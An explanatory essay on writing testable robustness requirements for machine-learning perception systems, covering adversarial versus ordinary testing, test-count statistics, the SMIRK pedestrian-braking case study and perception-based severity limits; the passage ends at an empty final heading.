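# Robustness requirements for AI systems: setting the target before testing

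## What a robustness requirement says and how it is tested

A robustness requirement states, before testing, what behaviour an AI system must maintain, under which disturbances, to what level and with what confidence. Engineers write these requirements because a model that does well on ordinary test data often does worse when its inputs change, whether through fog, a scratched lens, a typing error or a person who wants the system to fail. The word "robustness" covers all of these cases, so a general promise of robustness is hard to check. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the assessment method of the French research programme Confiance.ai. It repeats a definition from an international standards report on which a robust system keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could show.

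Testers can use the definition in *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), which calls a model robust if the changes in a specified domain do not push its predictive performance below a permitted tolerance level. The tolerance depends on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions has less room for error than a spam filter. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and builds on an earlier account by Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote.

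### From a vague demand to a testable one

Suppose a carmaker orders a camera unit that reads traffic signs, and writes into the contract that "the sign reader must be robust to bad weather". Two engineers could test the same unit against this requirement and reach opposite verdicts because one tested it in drizzle and the other in a snowstorm. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, discuss the same problem with the requirement "The system shall be secure". They propose rewriting each requirement as a scenario that specifies a stimulus, its source, the environment, the part of the system that receives the stimulus, the response, and a measure of the response. The sign reader's requirement needs to be rewritten in a similar way.

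The carmaker and the supplier must first agree on the system boundary. A team can test the classifier alone, the model that assigns a label to an image, on photographs with computer-drawn fog, but a test of the whole unit must account for water on the windscreen and a camera that loses focus in the cold. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that model developers often work in a separate team or an outside firm and never learn what the surrounding system will require of their model. In this example, the boundary runs from the windscreen to the label that the unit passes to the car's speed assistant.

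The next part of the requirement is the behaviour to maintain. "Reads signs correctly" does not specify whether reporting nothing counts as a failure. A unit that stays silent whenever it is unsure will misread fewer signs but miss more of them, and a driver may mind one error more than the other. *Lost in Vagueness* says that performance measures often trade off against each other, so a team has to understand the system's function and risks before choosing which measure to protect. In the example, both a wrong speed limit and a missed sign count as failures.

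The operating conditions are the circumstances in which the carmaker intends drivers to use the unit. In driving, engineers call them the operational design domain. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that when a model fails under a disturbance, the fault lies in an inadequate definition of these conditions and the inputs they produce. It compares this to conventional airborne software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. The argument is persuasive for fog, which anybody can foresee and whose frequency weather services record. It is less persuasive for a sticker designed to fool the unit, since nobody knows how often one will turn up.

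Within the operating conditions, the team lists the disturbance set, with a severity for each disturbance. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) does this for car cameras. The researchers sort the causes of a degraded image into five groups, from manufacturing variation to electromagnetic interference, and give each cause a few discrete states. A lens scratch, for example, can be normal, low or high. They combine the states within each group and remove the impossible combinations, which leaves 108 situations for the group of causes that come from everyday use. Across all five groups, there are about 80 million combinations. Each subset of these conditions specifies where an ordinary performance requirement applies, so robustness is the range of conditions over which the performance must hold.

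The paper is a position paper, and its expert judgements are illustrative. It defines a "low" scratch as one that the AI can tolerate and a "high" scratch as one that impairs detection. This makes a requirement to withstand low scratches circular, because the system meets it by definition. A severity scale should rest on something measurable without running the system, such as visibility in metres or the share of the lens that a scratch covers.

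The metric is the quantity that the tester will compute. Brower-Sinning and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hypothetical app for identifying flowers in a botanical garden must recognise blurry photographs at the same rate as sharp ones. The tester compares the two with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard check for a difference between two samples, at a significance level of 0.05. If "pass" means only that the test found no significant difference, a small sample makes passing easier. For example, a fall from 18 correct out of 20 sharp photographs to 14 out of 20 blurry ones gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the app would still pass. A fixed ceiling on the failure rate avoids this problem, because a small sample then makes the requirement harder to meet.

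With invented numbers, the carmaker's sentence might now read:

> The unit shall report the correct speed limit for a sign 30 metres ahead on public roads in Germany, by day and by night, at speeds up to 100 km/h. It shall do so in fog with visibility of 60 metres or more, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, and with wet snow on up to a tenth of the sign, whether these occur alone or together. It shall misread or miss at most 1% of signs over the mix of these conditions in the regional weather records. The supplier shall show this with 95% confidence. The unit passes if it makes no error in 299 independent encounters drawn from that mix.

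The last sentence is the acceptance criterion, the rule that turns a test result into a pass or a fail. Readers can now dispute a particular part of the requirement. For example, a Norwegian buyer may want it to cover more snow, and a safety engineer may find 1% far too high.

### Failure rate and worst case

Ordinary disturbances, such as weather that affects a camera, occur without anyone choosing them to cause a failure. A tester samples them in proportion to how often they occur in use, applies them to the system, and counts the failures. In an adversarial test, a person or an optimisation program instead searches the permitted changes for one that makes the system fail.

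The two tests estimate different quantities. Write f for the system, x for an input, y for the right answer and c for a disturbance. Inputs follow a distribution D and disturbances a distribution C, which reflects how often each one occurs. S is the set of permitted disturbances, with no frequencies attached. Ordinary testing estimates the failure rate

p = Pr[ f(c(x)) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D and c drawn from C,

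and adversarial testing goes after the worst-case failure rate

q = Pr[ f(c(x)) ≠ y for at least one c in S ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, state the contrast in terms of accuracy. They define "corruption robustness" as the average accuracy over corruptions drawn at roughly their real-world frequency, which equals 1 − p. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any added change below a fixed size can cause. Read literally, their formula applies the same change to every image, whereas the formula for q allows a different change for each image, which is the usual assumption about an attacker. The training method of Madry and colleagues, as described in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts* (2023),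 also searches for the most damaging change to each image before averaging over images.

Worst-case measures are also used when there is no attacker. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested traffic-sign classifiers mainly against changes that occur on roads, such as rotated signs and uneven light. They counted an image as robust only if the network labeled it correctly under every change that the tested property permits. They explain the score with the example of a model that is 86.5% robust to rotations of up to 15 degrees. For each of the other 13.5% of images, the tester found at least one angle in that range that produces a wrong label. The share of rotated signs that the model mislabels can be much lower. For example, a classifier that fails on every sign at exactly one of a thousand equally likely angles has a failure rate p of 0.1% and a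 worst-case failure rate q of 100%.

Ordinary testing therefore cannot replace a search. Suppose one in a million of the permitted disturbances causes a failure. The chance that 300 random tests all miss these failures is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰, or about 0.9997. A tester would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A directed search may need far fewer, because many systems change measurably as the input gets closer to causing a failure. For example, a classifier's confidence in the right label may drop a little with each change, and the search program can continue in the direction that lowers it. Without such a signal, the search may do no better than random testing.

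Berghoff and colleagues' results show how much one network's performance can differ between the two kinds of test. One of their classifiers labelled 99.0% of unaltered test images correctly, and the other 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% against random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness. When the test allowed every pixel to shift independently by a small amount, the more accurate classifier was robust on virtually none of the images, while the other was robust on about half. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the network that did worse under this test. The team trained both models with limited resources and expects carmakers' models to do better on average, so the scores are weak evidence about cars on the road. The gap between the two kinds of test does not depend on whether the scores carry over to those cars. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation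 Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) reviews earlier work that had already established that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack.

A severe enough adversarial test could make ordinary testing unnecessary if every disturbance in C also belonged to S. Then p could never exceed q, and a proven upper limit on q would also be an upper limit on p. But in most adversarial tests S contains tiny changes to pixels, while fog is a large change that leaves the image easy for a person to read. An attack can also miss disturbances that would cause an error, so the share of inputs it breaks is only a lower limit on q. For some image classifiers, a mathematical proof can replace the search. A defence can also fail against attackers and still help against common disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that Adversarial Logit Pairing, which attackers had already bypassed,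 still brought substantial gains against such disturbances.

An adversarial test also needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. It serves the same purpose as weather records in a non-adversarial test. For the sign reader, one threat model is a prankster with a sheet of stickers, and another is a laboratory that owns the same camera unit and can query it a million times. Berghoff and colleagues observe that attacks differ so much in the effort they require that some are unrealistic for a given use. A requirement that doesn't describe the attacker is too vague, just as "robust to bad weather" is.

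An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. If a supplier adds a filter that smooths away suspicious pixel patterns, last year's attacks will probably fail, and the supplier will be tempted to report success. But an attacker who knows about the filter will look for patterns that survive smoothing. Hendrycks and Dietterich, and Berghoff and colleagues, both note that other researchers later broke many published defences. The failure of attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that it works, unless the threat model gives a good reason why the attacker could not learn of the defence.

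### How many tests a claim needs

The sign reader's requirement uses the figure 299 because that is the smallest number of tests that, if all succeed, supports "at most 1% failures" with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance that n independent tests would all succeed would be 0.99ⁿ, which is just above 5% for 298 tests and 4.95% for 299. A unit that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. The 1% is a confidence bound, a limit on the true failure rate that the tester computes from a finite number of tests. The 95% is not the probability that this particular unit meets that limit, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the unit beforehand.

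A team may prefer a plan that forgives one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and this drops below 5% at 473 tests. Forgiving two failures takes 628. The longer plans are no laxer towards a unit at the limit, and they are much fairer to a good one:

| Plan | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
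| 299 tests, no failure allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 tests, one failure allowed | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 tests, two failures allowed | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A unit twice as good as the contract requires fails the shortest test plan nearly four times out of five, so a supplier who wants to pass has to build in a wide margin or pay for more tests.

Stricter limits require proportionally more tests. If no test fails, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995 tests and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Applying a limit separately to each situation also requires more tests. If a carmaker wanted the 1% limit to hold in each of the 108 everyday-use situations that Shahbeigi and colleagues list, it would need 32,292 tests without a failure. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the problem of identifying the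 most critical situations to future work.

All of these figures rest on assumptions that real test programmes often break. The tests must be independent, but three hundred frames from one foggy drive share the same fog, road and lens condition, and may provide little more information than a handful of separate encounters. The sample must also come from the distribution that the requirement names. If the supplier collects its foggy signs on a test track near the factory, the bound holds only for foggy signs there. Someone must judge each result correctly, because a mislabelled test image can hide a failure or make a correct response look like one. The unit must also stay the same throughout, because a software update partway through splits the programme into two shorter tests of different units.

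The team must also choose its plan before it sees any results. A supplier might aim for 299 tests without a failure, get one failure, and then extend the run to 473 because the longer plan allows one. Either plan alone would pass a unit whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time. Switching between them this way raises that to about 7.6%, even though nobody has falsified anything.

The same arithmetic applies to adversarial tests, but more narrowly. A tester can draw 299 signs at random, run a fixed attack on each, and bound how often that attack succeeds. The bound accounts for the random choice of signs, but a better attack's success rate could exceed it.

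### Why the target comes first

The main reason to fix the requirement before testing is that repeated tries raise the chance of passing by luck. A unit exactly at the 1% limit passes a test at 95% confidence 5% of the time. If its maker gets 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Retraining the model, using a second batch of test images, changing the definition of a missed sign, or deciding to leave out night-time images can each amount to another try. If the maker reports only the successful try, a reader cannot distinguish it from a pass on the first try.

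The figure applies to independent attempts by a unit exactly at the limit. Repetition helps a much worse unit far less, and one that fails 2% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A team can correct for repeated attempts only if it counts them. If it knows in advance that it will need 20, it can require 597 clean tests in each attempt instead of 299, which holds the overall chance of a false pass to 5%.

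Leaving the choice of metric open does similar damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark, ImageNet-C, from 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and they hoped that a fixed set would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Their results show why the measure must be set in advance along with the data. They compared image classifiers against an older network, AlexNet. Newer networks had lower mean error on corrupted images, with ResNet-50 scoring 76.7 to AlexNet's 100. A second measure subtracts each network's errors on clean images to capture how much corruption worsens its performance. Robustness seemed to decline slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets on that measure. Both measures are reasonable, so a developer who chose between them after seeing the numbers could report either progress or the lack of it.

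A third way to move the target is to change the severity of the disturbance. Awadid and Robert say that, before testing, the requirement must set a maximum tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of disturbance. The tester applies the disturbance and checks that the model's behaviour stays within that limit of its behaviour on undisturbed data. If the difference is slightly too large, however, their process allows the tester to reduce the intensity until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much fog a sign-reading model can tolerate, but it cannot show that the model met the original requirement, so a report should present the two findings separately.

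Some teams guard against this by storing the requirement in the test software itself. *MLTEing Models* (2023) describes a process in which developers and the people who will use the model negotiate a specification, save it with a software library, and only then collect evidence against it. The EU AI Act likewise calls for providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics they defined beforehand. A small survey suggests this practice is not yet common. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, accuracy and related properties made up about 19% of the answers, and no other property exceeded about 6%.

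One objection to setting the target first is that nobody knows a sensible limit until some testing has taken place. An engineer who has never run the sign reader in fog cannot say whether requiring it to work at 60 metres of visibility is trivial or unachievable. Several of the works above support this objection. Ben Braiek and Khomh concede that natural shifts in data are often unanticipated. Shahbeigi and colleagues include experiments in their procedure because the effect of a disturbance on the image may be unknown at the start. Berghoff and colleagues treat testing as a cycle in which each round uncovers failures, such as those in direct sunlight, that suggest new properties to test. They also found that disturbances compound, and hardly anyone could have specified the right figure for a combination beforehand. Shifting and rescaling the image together reduced robustness to 85.5%, while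 the same changes made separately left it at 94.7% and 93.0%.

To keep exploring separate from deciding, the team runs a pilot, uses what it learns to set the requirement, freezes it, and then tests on data it did not use in the pilot. If it later has to change the requirement, it records the change and the reason, and tests again on data it has not yet used. This requires more data, and data for rare conditions such as heavy snow may be hard to collect twice.

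A pilot is a good guide to which disturbances matter, how to measure their severity and which combinations to include, but a poor guide to the tolerable failure rate, which depends on the harm a misread road sign can do and on what drivers can correct. A team that sets the rate at whatever the pilot achieved is describing its product rather than setting a requirement for it. If the pilot shows that the product cannot reach a rate that the harm justifies, the team should improve the product or narrow its conditions of use, and tell the buyer which it has done.

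Attacks are hard to specify in advance because a list of them may be obsolete within months, and an adaptive attack depends on a defence that the team may still be building. The team can instead freeze the threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget. Testers should remain free to devise new attacks within those limits.

The broadest evidence on what auditors and developers think of such rules comes from Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. An audit, as they use the term, goes further than a test because the auditor judges whether the available evidence supports a stated claim of robustness. They searched the research literature, kept 74 of 2,890 records, and drew from them 43 things that a method for auditing robustness should provide for. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate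 each item, and 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". By the researchers' own thresholds, 41 items had strong support and the other two had support. After comments from the practitioners, the researchers added a 44th item on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

Two of the items, each supported by 81.25% of respondents, concern setting the target first. One is that an audit should define its claim, the system boundary, the kinds of disturbance and the justified exclusions. The other is that experts should take part early, while the team is still deciding on the tests and acceptable results. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that an audit should define its claim clearly before choosing tests, rather than start from whatever test is available. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and others asked for common measures without a single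 compulsory method.

The respondents did agree, but their agreement is weak evidence. The researchers found them through GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8% of the people invited replied. Some 40% of the sample had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should be well scoped and well documented, and the researchers themselves say such wording may have encouraged favourable answers. Nobody has yet applied the 44 items in a real audit of robustness, so it is unknown whether they lead to better audits or help two auditors of the same system reach the same verdict.

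## A pedestrian-braking system: targets from hazards and from human sight

To set a tolerable failure rate, engineers need to turn a harm on the road into a number that a tester can check. They can start with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could hurt someone and limiting the errors that would cause those harms. They can also start with human sight, measuring how far an image can deteriorate before people stop recognising what it shows, and requiring the system to recognise images with at least that much deterioration.

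*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example of setting targets from hazards. It presents the requirements, test results and safety case for SMIRK, an open research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

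SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds if neither changes course or speed, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. This neural network draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. Another network, the unfamiliar-input detector, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. It compresses the picture, rebuilds it, and rejects it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. If the detection also passes a check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

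The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a clearly marked single-lane country road through open fields. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, the sensors are clean, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### From two hazards to a set of limits

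Engineers from all the partner organisations met to analyse the hazards and identified two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when no pedestrian is there, which they call ghost braking. They rated each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how well the driver could prevent it. A missed pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

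The safety requirement for the whole system covers both hazards. SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians in every valid scenario once the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. It turned the "only if" into a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The team took the four-second threshold from an earlier braking system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

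It then set six numerical limits for the software that recognises pedestrians. They apply once the radar has reported an object less than four seconds away:

- It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It must raise no more than 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of the five.
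- It must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

Four robustness requirements cover pedestrians within 50 metres and in the camera's view. The software must perform as required in every situation within the operating conditions, and it must identify pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. These requirements have no separate numerical targets. The team checks them by repeating its measurements on subsets of the test data, such as those showing running pedestrians or children.

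The hazard analysis explains why the limits cover both misses and false alarms, but the figures come from elsewhere. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), which covers a similar system. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The team confirmed that SMIRK could reach 93%, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but the figure does not follow from the ratings of severity and control.

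A full derivation would also need the rate at which the car meets each situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carmaker tolerates one ghost braking in 100,000 km and the radar reports a harmless object on a collision course once every 1,000 km. SMIRK may then brake for at most one in 100 of these objects. At ten images a second, a four-second approach yields 40 images. If a single false alarm is enough to start braking, a limit of 0.025% on each image of a harmless object would keep braking within one in 100 objects, however the errors cluster. The limit would have to be lower on a road with more bins and bollards.

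The limit on runs of images is the published limit most closely tied to the hazard. Missing a pedestrian in one image delays detection by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about two metres. Missing the same pedestrian in several consecutive images can use up the whole braking distance, and an average miss rate does not distinguish the two cases. The limit on runs is also stricter than it appears. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians at random would miss two or more times in about 4% of five-image runs. It would have to miss no more than about 3.3% to stay within the permitted 1% of runs.

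The distances fit the four-second rule fairly well, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. They fit less well if the pedestrian is running towards the car at nearly 15 km/h. The two are then about 94 metres apart four seconds before impact, so the limits that stop at 80 metres do not apply for the first 0.6 seconds of those four.

### Tests on pedestrians the detector had not met

The team generated its images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five basic shapes. Each figure crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scenarios, which varied the speed, the angle or position, and the distance. The developers trained the detector on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder. They tested it themselves on another man and woman, and on spheres and cones. For the final tests, the team held back a businesswoman, a child, a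 male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner firm that had no part in developing the model, led these tests on 208,884 images.

| Measure in the final tests | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the unfamiliar-input detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
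| False alarms per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image runs with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as judged | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The software easily met the limits on position error and processing speed. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the whole-system tests took 51.6 milliseconds to process.

The pedestrian detector alone raised 330 false alarms, about half of them for pyramids, which exceeded the overall limit of 158. The developers had chosen its confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a pedestrian, to meet the limit on their own data, but that threshold did not keep false alarms within the limit on new shapes. With the unfamiliar-input detector switched on, false alarms fell to 23, none of them for a cube or a pyramid.

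All 23 came from images in which the network had drawn a poor box around a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues attribute most of them to distant children, but in their tables only five involve children and 21 lie within 50 metres. They count a detection as correct if the network's box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area the two cover together. With less overlap, it counts as a false alarm, even though a pedestrian is there and braking would be right. *Ghost braking* and *false alarm* therefore mean different things, and the team recommends training for anyone who has to read such results. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022) addresses the same problem and proposes separate categories of error.

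SMIRK's requirement allows 1% of runs of images to fail, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the unfamiliar-input detector switched on, 2.3% of runs failed, so SMIRK met the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. A reader cannot tell whether the 3% limit corrects an error in the specification or relaxes a target that the system had missed.

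The choice of denominator also affects the results. The first row divides correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. Of the images that do show a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9% on its own and 98.0% when combined with the unfamiliar-input detector. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an undated page from the German research organisation, gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of the usual safety expectations and says that current networks fall short of them. SMIRK's scores are not comparable with that expectation, because its pedestrians walk alone through an empty landscape in good light.

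The false-alarm limit is more lenient because its denominator includes images of pedestrians. Ghost braking can only happen when the object ahead is not a pedestrian, but about 96% of the images within 80 metres show one. All 158 false alarms that the limit allows could fall on the other 5,880 images, a rate of 2.7%. A tester could also bring a failing detector under the limit by adding more pictures of pedestrians. A limit per image without a pedestrian, or per harmless object, would match the hazard more closely.

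The unfamiliar-input detector prevents ghost braking by rejecting detections, so it can also reject a real pedestrian. In the final tests it removed 307 false alarms but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. In the developers' own tests it had added only 20 misses. The larger increase appeared when Infotiv's engineers used pedestrian figures that neither the training nor the earlier tests had included.

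Most of the added misses involve the construction worker, the only adult man in the final tests. Misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for him and from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. Borg and colleagues do not break his results down by distance, but all three pedestrian figures moved through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,012 images that show a pedestrian within 50 metres. On that estimate, the software missed him in nearly 9% of the images he appears in, above both the 7% limit and the 3.2% average for all three figures.

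Borg and colleagues did check children separately, because the detector had the most trouble with them. Within 80 metres it found them 99.4% of the time, and nearly all the false alarms for children were farther away. The construction worker needed the same check. The requirement that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance sets no separate limit for each appearance, so a good average can hide a failure on one of them. Construction workers also spend more time on roads than most people. The consequences could be worse than a miss rate suggests, because once SMIRK rejects an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter.

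Pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view were even harder to detect. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the complete software missed 22%. Borg and colleagues expected this because partly hidden pedestrians are known to be difficult to detect, and they recorded it in a log of erroneous behaviour. Partial views appear in the team's data requirements but not in its robustness requirements on pose, size and appearance.

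The team also tested the whole system, including the brakes. It identified 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the brakes hardly slowed the car before impact. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres a second. Both count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, whether or not braking can prevent it. In 13 further scenarios with basic shapes, SMIRK never braked. The team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their values and reported success again. Even if the 25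 scenarios had been drawn at random from real encounters, 25 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Between the simulator and the road

These results come from one simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, warns on the project page that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. SMIRK's developers assume, but do not show, that the rest of the car complies with ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in automotive electronics.

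Part of the gap comes from the simulator's limited variety. Hardly anything in it moves apart from the clouds and whatever the team adds, so the detector had little chance to mistake anything else for a person. The system never braked for a cube or a pyramid, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to dogs, bins or a coat on a fence. The eight human figures are also a small sample of pedestrians, and the detector's trouble with one new set of clothes suggests that more figures would reveal more failures. The large number of images does not help much, since the 202,712 final test images with a pedestrian all show the same three people.

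The radar is another weak point. In the simulator, every pedestrian reflects radar the same way, and every basic shape reflects it like a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic reflections might have changed the results. This matters because SMIRK uses the camera only after the radar has detected something. If the radar missed a pedestrian, the car could hit them even though the camera software had stayed within all its limits.

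Borg and colleagues believe the requirements would carry over to real vehicles and that the work on data and deployment would change most. They have not tested this, and some of them found in earlier work that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. The tests are better evidence that the requirements can be checked, and that checking them reveals trade-offs, than evidence of how many collisions such a system would prevent.

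### A limit based on what people can still see

SMIRK's operating conditions exclude fog, rain, darkness and dirt, so its team never had to decide how much of each the camera software should withstand. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for that decision. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to do a task, it should not affect the machine's ability either.

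To apply the rule, they need to measure a change by its effect on a viewer. The settings of the image software will not do, because brightening a dark photograph makes it easier to read while the same adjustment can ruin a bright one. They use an existing measure called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which compares a changed image with its original. A value of 1 means that the quality is as good as the original's, and lower values mean that a viewer would find it worse. They define the visual change as

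Δ = 1 − VIF,

and set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. In one of their examples, a moderate change scores 0.507 and a severe one 0.985. This gives a tester a severity scale that does not depend on the system under test, and so avoids the circular definition of a "low" scratch in Shahbeigi and colleagues' work on car cameras.

The researchers chose the kinds of image change using a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, of which 954 concerned images. Of the 50 image changes in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist. Of these, 31 could vary continuously, and the experiments covered eight. The rule about human sight sets how severe a change the machine must withstand, but only for changes on the list, so it still depends on a hazard analysis.

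About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then said whether the picture showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 40,000 answers on changed images and 40,000 on originals for the main set of photographs, which came from ImageNet.

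The researchers then sorted the changed images by Δ, smoothed the results, and looked for the point at which people's performance fell significantly below their performance on the originals. They did this separately for two measures, how often people were right and how often they gave the same answer to a changed image as others had given to its original. These are the limits for ImageNet photographs:

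| Change to the image | Δ up to which people stay as accurate | Δ up to which their answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The figures are less precise than their two decimal places imply. For brightness, a worked example in the same paper uses 0.80 and 0.86. The figures also apply only to photographs similar to those in the experiment. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the limit for accuracy in frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras.

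Each column sets the limit for one requirement. For changes up to the limit in the first column of figures, *correctness-preservation* requires the machine to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. For changes up to the limit in the other column, *prediction-preservation* requires its answers to match those it gave on the originals at least as often as they do when the change is barely noticeable. A team can test prediction-preservation on unlabelled images, because the test only compares the machine's own answers.

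In a small example from the paper, the classifier ResNet-50 met the requirement for correctness but failed the requirement for stable answers. It recognised the car in one of three photographs and in two of six brightened versions, so its accuracy stayed at a third. It failed on stability because it gave the same answer as before for all three slightly brightened images but for only two of the three that had changed more.

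In this example, a classifier that misses two of every three cars still meets the correctness requirement, because it is compared only with its own performance on clear images. Both requirements limit how much a disturbance may worsen performance, but neither sets a minimum level of performance, which a safety requirement would also need.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on recognising cars, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell short by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for the six ImageNet models and by 0.8 to 8 points for the seven CIFAR-10 models. For some ImageNet models, answers stayed the same slightly more often than required, but the margin was too small to rule out chance.

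The pass rule makes this result look worse than it is. A model passes only if its results show with 95% confidence that its accuracy does not drop. A model whose true accuracy did not change would pass only 5% of the time, so in practice a model has to do better on degraded images than on clear ones. People faced an easier test, because the range of changes they "tolerate" extends until a drop in their performance becomes statistically significant. As with the flower app, a small sample can hide a real drop, and the model would then be required to handle even worse images.

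A stated tolerance would correct much of this. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under random noise, and the upper confidence bound on the drop was about 1.5 points. The model would therefore fail a requirement of no drop but pass one that allowed a drop of two points. The size of the tolerance has to come from the hazard analysis, as the experiments on human sight give no basis for it.

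The paper's claim to find weaknesses that other benchmarks miss is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Hu and colleagues show that ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart cover some of the human range poorly. For example, they include too little frost, and some of their brightness changes go beyond what people tolerate. The paper also shows that the new requirements change how models rank. Under random noise, the model that ranked first for accuracy ranked fifth of six for stable answers. But the six models differed in stability by only about 0.13 percentage points, while the standard deviation of ResNet-50's estimate was 0.45 points, so the order could easily change in another test.

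### What each method leaves out

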